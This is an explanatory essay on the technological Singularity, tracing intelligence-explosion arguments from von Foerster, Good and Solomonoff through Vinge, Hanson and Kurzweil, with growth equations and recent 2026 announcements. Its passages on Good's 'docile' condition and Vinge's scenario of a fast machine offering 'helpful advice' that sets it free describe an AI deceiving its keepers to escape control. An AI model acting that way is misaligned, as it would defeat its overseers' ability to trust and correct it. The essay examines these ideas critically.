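# The Singularity: Planning Framework or Apocalyptic Narrative?

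## What the Singularity means and what is in dispute

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds more intelligent than any human drive technical progress so fast, or make it so strange, that people living now cannot foresee what follows. Writers have discussed versions of it since the 1950s, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in a 1993 essay. Some people who expect the Singularity want to plan for it and steer it. Others, including many who share their hopes for technology, see it as a version of an old religious story in which the present world soon ends and a better one replaces it.

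In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 and that Stripe had been "operating on that basis" since. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects similar announcements from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the world was in the "foothills".

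People who use the term "the Singularity" do not all mean the same thing by it. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that Stripe meant a major inflection point in long-term trends, though Stripe concedes in its letter that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The evidence Stripe gave Kahn came from its own business data: incorporations through its company-formation service had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the text of a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, uses the term to mean that AI has begun to speed up science as a whole.

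Scholarly definitions are not much more precise. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, a description that would also have fitted the Industrial Revolution. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature, including two that conflict. Some writers use the term for ever-accelerating change, while others use it for the moment when acceleration ends and change begins to slow.

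### Three claims under one word

Most of the nine meanings fall into three groups, a division Sandberg traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. The best-known version is *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

- **Accelerating change.** People expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technology helps to build technology, so change speeds up. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that a forecaster can therefore date the arrival of particular inventions, AI among them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main advocate.
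- **The event horizon.** Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, because a person who knew what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as clever. This was Vinge's meaning.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until minds vastly beyond the human appear. The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965.

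Current writers usually tie the third idea, an intelligence explosion, to AI alone. They use the term to mean a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Making any prediction past that arrival contradicts the strong event horizon claim, and assuming that superhuman engineers would improve chips only at the human pace contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

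Even the core claims can hold independently of each other. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, larger populations have more ideas, ideas raise output, and extra output feeds extra people. Growth accelerates without limit, although the model includes no machines or superhuman minds. Conversely, the horizon does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which human intelligence stays fixed and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Even without feedback, the machines eventually pass the human level, and from then on the reason for Vinge's worry applies.

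In *Singularity* (1998), an email to a discussion list, Vinge reduced his case to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it yields would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen but did not count them as part of the concept.

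An intelligence explosion could also follow a long slowdown. Clark told the IMF that in most countries research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. That counts against the view that technology always accelerates, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop that starts late and from a low base. The loop might also stall early, for example for lack of better chips or training data. If it left AI only slightly better than the best human researchers, the world would be strange, but forecasters could still predict a good deal about it.

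So evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others. Stripe's figures, taken at face value, show that company founding is changing fast, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI research can set off a chain reaction.

The strong form of the horizon claim looks like the weakest of these claims. Someone who knows a system's goal, and knows that the system is good at achieving it, can often foresee the result without foreseeing the steps. Yudkowsky illustrated the horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have predicted that Deep Blue would beat a club player. "Less understandable" is therefore a safer claim than "unpredictable", and it still allows some planning.

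### The growth equation

Much of the argument about acceleration comes down to one equation, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as the standard starting point:

$dA/dt = kA^r$

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r, the returns to research effort, determines how strongly current capability affects further progress. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress when r is 1, more than doubles it when r is above 1, and less than doubles it when r is below 1.

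Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that capability begins by growing at 10 percent a year whatever the value of r. The three cases then diverge:

| r | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 | no value |

With r at 0.5, the first doubling takes about 8.3 years and the second about 11.7. Capability keeps rising, but in percentage terms the process is running out of breath. With r at 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r at 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5, the third 1.25, and infinitely many of them fit in before year 10. This is hyperbolic growth: the rate rises with size so strongly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. (Some authors define r as a ratio instead of an exponent. Their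 numbers differ from these, but the dividing line is still 1.)

Mathematicians call the blow-up at year 10 a singularity. On a graph it is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches as it rises without limit. Almost nobody who predicts the Singularity means that progress will become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" last among his nine meanings of the term, remarks that few, if any, find it plausible, and regrets that the shared word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Ord likewise doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then.

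Kremer's model of human population, for example, uses the same equation with r equal to 2. He found that over the last million years the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the number of people. Population left the hyperbolic curve in the 1970s. The formula had described a very long stretch of history, and its asymptote had correctly marked a date before which some factor missing from the equation would have to take over. Sandberg uses this kind of reasoning against growth theorists who reject any equation that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. Such an equation can fit the next few decades even if it fails later.

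Some quantities can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If a system's rate of correct answers on one kind of task rises to 100 percent, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

Whether progress counts as accelerating can also depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord is unsure that either scale is the natural one, and general intelligence is much harder to score than chess.

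Growth can be alarming without being hyperbolic. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would eventually grow faster than any exponential but never reach an asymptote. Even Kurzweil, whose name is attached to the Singularity, preferred an equation of this milder type, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Ord goes further, arguing that if AI only made its own development ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the dangers. For anyone who has to prepare, how far and how quickly capability rises before something stops it matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

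### Who is arguing

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the current limits of the human body and mind, for instance to live much longer or think better. It does not require any belief about the Singularity. A transhumanist might care about gene therapy and have no opinion on superintelligence.

The word Singularitarian came out of the Extropians, an early transhumanist circle. Mark Plus, one of its members, defined it in 1991 as someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. By 2000, Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* was asking readers not only to regard the Singularity as possible, secular and good for the world, but also to work towards it. Kurzweil's 2005 definition was less demanding (a person who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life), but the activist sense stuck. A Singularitarian expects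 a Singularity and thinks deliberate action should shape it. This change raised the stakes of being wrong, because an activist who is mistaken about the future can also spend a career, or other people's money, on the wrong thing.

Critical transhumanists are close to transhumanism, in their aims or through its institutions, but reject or doubt the Singularity as its organising idea. Some are technoprogressives, who favour human enhancement under democratic control and with fair access. The dispute between critical transhumanists and Singularitarians is partly a dispute within one movement, which may be why it has been so sharp.

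In the study of religion, millennialism means the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, often after a catastrophe. Critics apply the term to Singularitarians, who mostly resent it. In 2007 Yudkowsky listed "Apocalyptism" as a dreaded fourth meaning of the Singularity. He said outsiders reinvent it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article, concluding that some crazy nerds expect something huge but unspecified to happen. He complained that these outsiders learn none of the three theses he thought worth discussing.

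### Plausible, and useful

People who argue about the Singularity often confuse whether the event is plausible with whether the idea is a good guide to action, but answering the first question doesn't settle the second.

If the strong event horizon claim is true, the forecast is correct but nearly useless to a planner, because it implies that nothing can be said about what follows the event. Hanson's paraphrase of Vinge, "big changes will come when we get superhumans", has a similar problem even if it is entirely right. A city deciding whether to build a tram line needs a date, a rate, or at least some idea of which changes to expect, and the paraphrase includes none of these.

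A plan can also be sound even when the forecast behind it is not. Stripe told its investors that remaining private suits it best at such a moment because it can fund acquisitions and long investments without diluting their shares. That reasoning works if AI companies grow fast for several years, even if superhuman minds never arrive. Sandberg similarly argues that formal models of the Singularity help because they force people to state their assumptions, and that seeing how the outcome shifts when an assumption changes may be more useful than the prediction.

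The two questions are related. Preparing for an unlikely disaster can be sensible, as with fire insurance, but how much to spend depends on how unlikely the disaster is and what else the money could do. A critic who thinks the Singularity draws attention away from nearer problems is making an argument about priorities, and its strength depends partly on how likely the Singularity is.

A prediction can resemble a religious apocalypse and still be true. Warnings about nuclear war describe a sudden and total end to the world people know, and the warheads that could cause it exist. But the resemblance does weaken belief in the Singularity as evidence for it. If people have been drawn to stories like this for thousands of years, many sincere and intelligent people would probably believe in an intelligence explosion whether or not one is coming. Their conviction should therefore count for little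 compared with the arguments and measurements.

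## 1960 to 1993: the first arguments for a Singularity

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* that gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when the human population would become infinite. They described a loop in which population growth speeds up further growth. They did not write about thinking machines, but over the next three decades other writers applied the same loop to computers.

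### An infinite population

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding stops them, and then their numbers level off. The Illinois group argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against hunger, disease and weather, so its growth rate may rise with its size. If N, the number of people, replaces capability in the growth equation, this puts r at about 2, and the solution is a hyperbola:

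$N = 1.79 \times 10^{11} / (2026.87 - t)^{0.99}$

Here t is the date in years. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until then halves.

The group fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ, and the estimates differed from it by about 7 percent. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the evidence of his day. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact Friday was a joke. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would reach infinity.

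For some decades the formula's predictions were close, if anything a little low. The table compares them with the actual mid-year population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed on the website of Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about when the curve overtook it.

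The population's growth rate had started falling long before. It peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 percent, while the formula implied nearly 4 percent in 2000 and more than 15 percent in 2020. The population kept up with the formula for so long only because it had started above the curve.

Population growth slowed because fertility fell, from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than two and a half today. People had smaller families as they gained income, schooling and contraception. Famine did not cause the slowdown, since death rates fell and food supplies per person grew, much as von Foerster's Illinois group had expected. More people still produced more ideas, and more ideas still raised output, but the extra output no longer led to extra people, which broke the feedback loop. The group had suggested a "peoplo-stat",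 a control mechanism to hold families at just above two children, but most countries got close to that figure without one.

The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. A month before it, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software. Software could restore the broken link because, although a society can't turn money directly into more human researchers, anyone who can pay for the hardware can run more copies of a program if it can do research.

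### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, was already making an argument of this kind in the 1950s. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes him in 1959 predicting an "explosion" once a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be put to work on designing a better one. The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

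1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

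The third step is fairly secure. A machine far better at design than the people who built it should be able to improve on their work, including the machine itself, unless they had already reached the limit of what is physically possible.

The fourth step needs more support than Good gave it. Ord points out that Good assumed the process could be repeated, with the second machine designing a third and so on. Repetition alone isn't enough for an explosion, because each improvement also has to enable another that is large enough and comes soon enough. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and the second scores 150, but every later gain is half the previous one. The next scores are 175, 187.5 and 193.75, and they never pass 200. Or suppose the gains don't shrink, but the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth redesign is then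 finished after 1,023 years. Neither case is an explosion, though both satisfy Good's definition and his first three steps.

Good did offer some reasons to expect large gains. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could match a human baby at many times the cost, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In 1965 he guessed that if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built at all, one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. To argue that such a machine would be worth paying for, he cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and said an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more.

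Biology gives this some support, since Newton's brain can't have taken many more resources to grow than anyone else's. If human ability covers only a narrow band of the possible range, a project that reaches the bottom of the band may soon pass the top. But this argument is about the step from human to superhuman, and is little evidence of how hard the later steps would be.

I. J. Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. His argument concerns what would follow if such a machine existed, so the missed dates don't refute it, but they do suggest that he badly underestimated how hard the first one would be to build.

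People who quote Good often leave out his condition about control, which makes his promise sound unconditional. Organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops the sentence at "need ever make", and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, paraphrases the claim without the condition. The condition is also hard to meet, because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it. Its owners would have to trust that explanation before they had the control that would make trusting it safe. Good did take the stakes seriously, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

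### Solomonoff adds a clock

Good's argument has no time scale. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, supplied one twenty years later. Ord gives a stripped-down version of the idea. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI programs take over the research that produces the doublings. When the computers next double in speed, so do the researchers running on them, and the following doubling takes half as long:

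$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten of them, the computers are 1,024 times faster and about 34 hours of the four years remain. The eleventh has to be finished in 17 hours, including designing the new chips, making them and moving the researchers onto them.

The sum depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of research work as the one before. But Ord notes that Moore's Law has needed more and more labour. If each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much work, the researchers' increasing speed would only offset the extra work, so every doubling would take two years and there would be no explosion.

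The toy model also assumes that thinking is the only scarce input, although new generations of chips have needed ever more expensive factories. It sets no limit on how fast a computer can run or how quickly a factory can produce a new design. This turnaround time is central to Ord's later analysis of such models.

The original model is less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from computing costs that halved every four years, and used two equations:

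$dc/dt = Rx \qquad d(\ln x)/dt = 0.173\,c$

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation describes how this spending adds artificial researchers to the community, and the second describes how the community makes computing cheaper. The constant 0.173 reproduces the four-year halving in the cost of computing when the community stays at its original size.

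For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If one year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community (R = 1), this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

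Solomonoff estimated the costs for the middle case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million. Matching the world's computer scientists would take 10,000 such machines, which would cost $100 billion then and $100 million after 40 more years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from that point on would lead to the "infinity point" around 2036. Software was a separate problem. He considered a general theory of problem solving the main bottleneck and thought it might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

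Like later modellers, he expected the equations to fail before they reached infinity. He identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical part. That fall had depended on a series of new inventions, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow. He still thought it very likely that research capacity would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

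In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that his model might be too cautious, because two scientists who communicate well achieve more than twice as much as one, and the parts of a large machine would share information far better than people can. Von Foerster had applied the same idea to coalitions of people. This gain from communication works against the tendency of research to get harder, but Solomonoff did not measure either effect, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

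### Vinge's four routes

Vinge first used the term "singularity" in print in a short piece for *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Its central image, which Klainerman quotes, is that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge borrowed the word to describe a limit on human understanding, whereas the infinity in von Foerster's and Solomonoff's work was a feature of an equation.

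The full case came ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
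- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge thought that having several routes made the event more likely, because a failure on one would not block the others. But the routes were not independent, since he expected the first three to rely on better hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave an explicit range because a friend had teased AI enthusiasts for saying, for the past thirty years, that success was thirty years away. Vinge (2010) stood by the range, which ends four years from now.

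Unlike Good, Vinge described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that computers would match the brain within ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If the minority was right, hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Progress in chips would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

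Vinge did not think governments could prevent the Singularity. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also rejected Good's hope of a docile machine. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, in his view, have the equivalent of years to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour less restricted models.

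Vinge wanted more attention given to the route he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds. He suggested mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, better ways for groups to work over networks, and direct connections between computers and nerves. He argued that this route was probably much easier than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. So far, AI has advanced faster. By September 2026, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI was using as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while brain implants are still mostly experimental medical devices.

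Vinge had also hoped to show that amplification was safer, but he admitted that he could not. Enhancing individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry instincts from a violent evolutionary past, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. He was sure only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options.

### Planning past the wall

Vinge's claim about prediction poses a deeper problem for planners. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", and in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in a collection at Elon University, he described what lies beyond it as "completely unknowable". Yet he also wanted people to influence the outcome. He wrote in 1993 that even the largest avalanche starts with something small and that people are free to set the initial conditions, but he conceded that "it may not be clear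 what the right guiding nudge really is".

If the outcome is completely unknowable, this concession is too weak. Officials choosing in 1993 between funding AI and funding brain interfaces would need some reason to think that one of them leads to a better world after the Singularity, and any such reason requires predicting something about that world. Without one, they could still prepare for the loss of skilled jobs that Vinge expected before the Singularity, but they could not deliberately improve what came after it.

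Vinge did not keep to the strong claim. He expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, to merge and copy parts of themselves, and perhaps to use human-like minds as components in their machines. He also took the danger of extinction seriously. These are all predictions about what would happen after the Singularity, and someone who believed them would have reason to prefer some nudges to others. Solomonoff had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. He thought that very intelligent machines, with better models and far more computing power, could predict the results of social policies much better than anyone had before, although people might still ignore the predictions.

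The objection was one of several that readers put to Vinge in 1998, and his later talks left more room for planning. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presents the Singularity as one scenario among several, "the most likely of the non-disasters". Two years later, Vinge gave a talk about futures in which it never arrives. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* describes these as ranging from nuclear war to a "Golden Age" in which population settles at around three billion and education spreads. He could recommend a specific policy for the Golden Age, research into longer and healthier lives, because the people living in that future would still be human, with familiar needs.

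## 1998 to 2005: transhumanists divide over the Singularity

Conversations about the Singularity in the 1990s tended to wander, so in 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version of the idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people commented, but I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson were among those who did not. Vinge replied to every comment, and the argument continued from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians' email list, where anyone could join in.

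Vinge remarked that people he met usually doubted that machines would one day match human minds. Most of the thirteen were willing to suppose they would, so the group mostly attacked his claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable.

### The retreat from "unknowable"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that nobody can plan for an unknowable future, and he thought people could know quite a lot about this one. He argued that superhuman minds would have the power to reshape the world to suit their values, which would come from whoever built them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first such mind appears, and work out what kind of world would satisfy each of them. Bostrom added the condition that the builders make no serious mistake about the values they put in. Much of the later worry about AI is that they will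 make such a mistake, and the forecast would then fail in the case where planners most need it.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison, in which superhumans are to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and they also have general languages and a growing science of minds, so somebody could explain a new kind of mind to them even if they could not have invented it. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, thought that even insects can predict more about people than the comparison implies. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and so correctly predict the part of human behaviour that matters most to them. However, they can't anticipate other human actions that could harm them, such as building a car park.

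The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" meant. To predict something, you only need grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. Physics gives a few grounds for predictions even about superhuman minds, which presumably can't send signals faster than light.

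Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He instead made the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", though his hunch still favoured the stronger claim. He had also come to find it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's but would draw on vastly better intuition, much as people already depend on mental processes they are unaware of. He agreed that people should speculate about superhumans anyway, and said that this would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

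Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point, and that the real dispute was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become very strange over a billion years. Vinge suggested that the same change would probably take only a few years once superhuman AI arrived, and that such AI was only decades away.

### How fast, and how anyone would know

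Vinge defended the speed by comparing computers with human thought and evolution. Natural selection tests designs only as creatures live or die, while humans can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and he argued that computers would run such trials faster still. Hanson thought this fit history badly. Economic growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without brains running any faster, and computers had become far faster over the last century without much effect on growth. He also expected the easy improvements to come first. Computer tools had made chip engineers much more capable, but Moore's Law had not sped up because chips had become harder to design.

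Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that anything drastically smarter would quickly follow. He pointed out that scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. The comparison is not quite fair, because programmers can copy and edit a program but not a scientist. His stronger argument was that even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

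A few commenters distrusted the excitement. Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, said that futurists tend to fix on whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then space travel, and had now moved on to computing. He thought a million times more computing power might produce nothing better than "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case because it was plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence.

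David Brin, a novelist and physicist, placed the Singularity in a long line of secular hopes for transcendence, along with Marxism, eugenics and nuclear power too cheap to meter. He then said he believed in it anyway because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is itself a clear example of such hope. Vinge suspected that his own interest in the subject came from a hope that rational argument would end up satisfying "some kind of inner needs".

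The most useful part of Vinge's reply was a list of signs to watch for. He imagined a future in which the Singularity never happens because software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, so each thousandfold gain in computing power adds the same small amount. Repeated failures of large software projects would suggest that future. If engineers began to get their best results from less predictable, more biological methods, that would suggest the Singularity was coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Lasting unemployment caused by technology would be another sign of it. The sign about biological methods has held up well. Since about 2012, researchers have built the leading AI systems by training neural networks, whose behaviour nobody writes out line by line.

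### Hanson's two modes of growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, Hanson (1998) also asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow about as fast as computing power. Computing power was doubling every two years, while consumption per person was doubling about every 35 years.

In his model "capital" is anything that helps to make what people want, including skills, and some of it goes into making more capital. Investors are impatient, and they also expect to be richer later, so they will only fund projects whose return covers both their impatience and the growth in consumption. With Hanson's standard assumption about how people view risk, his equations reduce to this:

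$G = (p - n)\,\dfrac{f}{1 - f}$

G is the growth rate of the economy, and n is the growth rate of the population, then 1.4 percent a year. The rate of impatience, p, is 3 percent. Hanson derived it from evolution. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should lead people to value resources a generation from now half as much as resources today. The last quantity, f, is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the returns that investors keep. Other people receive the rest of the returns, for instance by copying an invention.

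If p and n stay fixed, the growth rate changes with f as follows:

| f | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 68% (1995) | 3.4% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 14.4% |
| 95% | 30.4% |
| 99% | 158% |

Hanson's slow mode is the left-hand side of his curve, where f is low and better technology mostly leads people to save more, barely changing the return they earn. He estimated that f rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995, while the return rose only from 3 to 5 percent over the whole period. As f approaches 100 percent, patience no longer limits growth, which depends instead on how good the available projects are and could become extremely fast. A straight line through his figures for f reaches 100 percent near 2150, or "roughly another century and a half" from when he wrote.

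This is thin evidence for a date. There are only four data points, the first comes from two countries, and Hanson himself called its growth figure very crude. The model is more useful for judging whether a new technology could bring on the fast mode early. It could do so only if it greatly raised the return on the worst project that investors still fund. Making a few projects very profitable is not enough, because rival investors would use up the extra profit racing to be first. Bottlenecks also limit the gains. If generating electricity became almost free, consumers would save little, since most of what they pay is for transporting it. Hanson asked anyone who believed in a sudden take-off to explain in ordinary economic terms how their technology would overcome these obstacles.

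A machine that could do nearly every human job is the obvious candidate, since almost every project uses labour. But it would also break the model's assumption that the population grows more slowly than 3 percent a year, because if copies of a program can work as people do, the number of workers could grow far faster. In his comment on Vinge, Hanson accepted that minds copied from brains into computers would escape the biological limits on reproduction and could set off spurts of growth. The estimate of 2150 is therefore best read as a forecast for an economy without such machines.

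### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected all this much sooner because of his law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his view as "a cascade of S-curves", in which each technology takes off and then levels out, but one that improves faster replaces it, so the overall trend stays exponential. Kurzweil traced this trend back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence.

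Kurzweil set out the mathematics in a published exchange with Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. But spending on computers was also growing exponentially, and including it makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. He said this matched the record, in which computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002.

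To turn the curve into dates, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 20 million billion calculations a second. By his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. By 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains. The estimate can be rough because, at one doubling a year, even a thousandfold increase in the computing required would delay the dates by only about a decade.

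A thinking machine would need software as well as hardware, and for that Kurzweil relied on neuroscience. He expected researchers to have worked out how the brain operates by 2029. By then, he predicted, a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning it would hold a typed conversation that a judge could not tell from a person's. He had publicly bet on that date. He put the Singularity later, around 2045, because he thought a machine passing the test would not immediately transform human life, and biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies would need time to mature.

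AI has advanced mainly by a different route, with companies training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil's dates could turn out to be about right even though his reason for them was wrong, but a government that had planned by his forecast and put its AI budget into brain scanning would have backed the wrong method.

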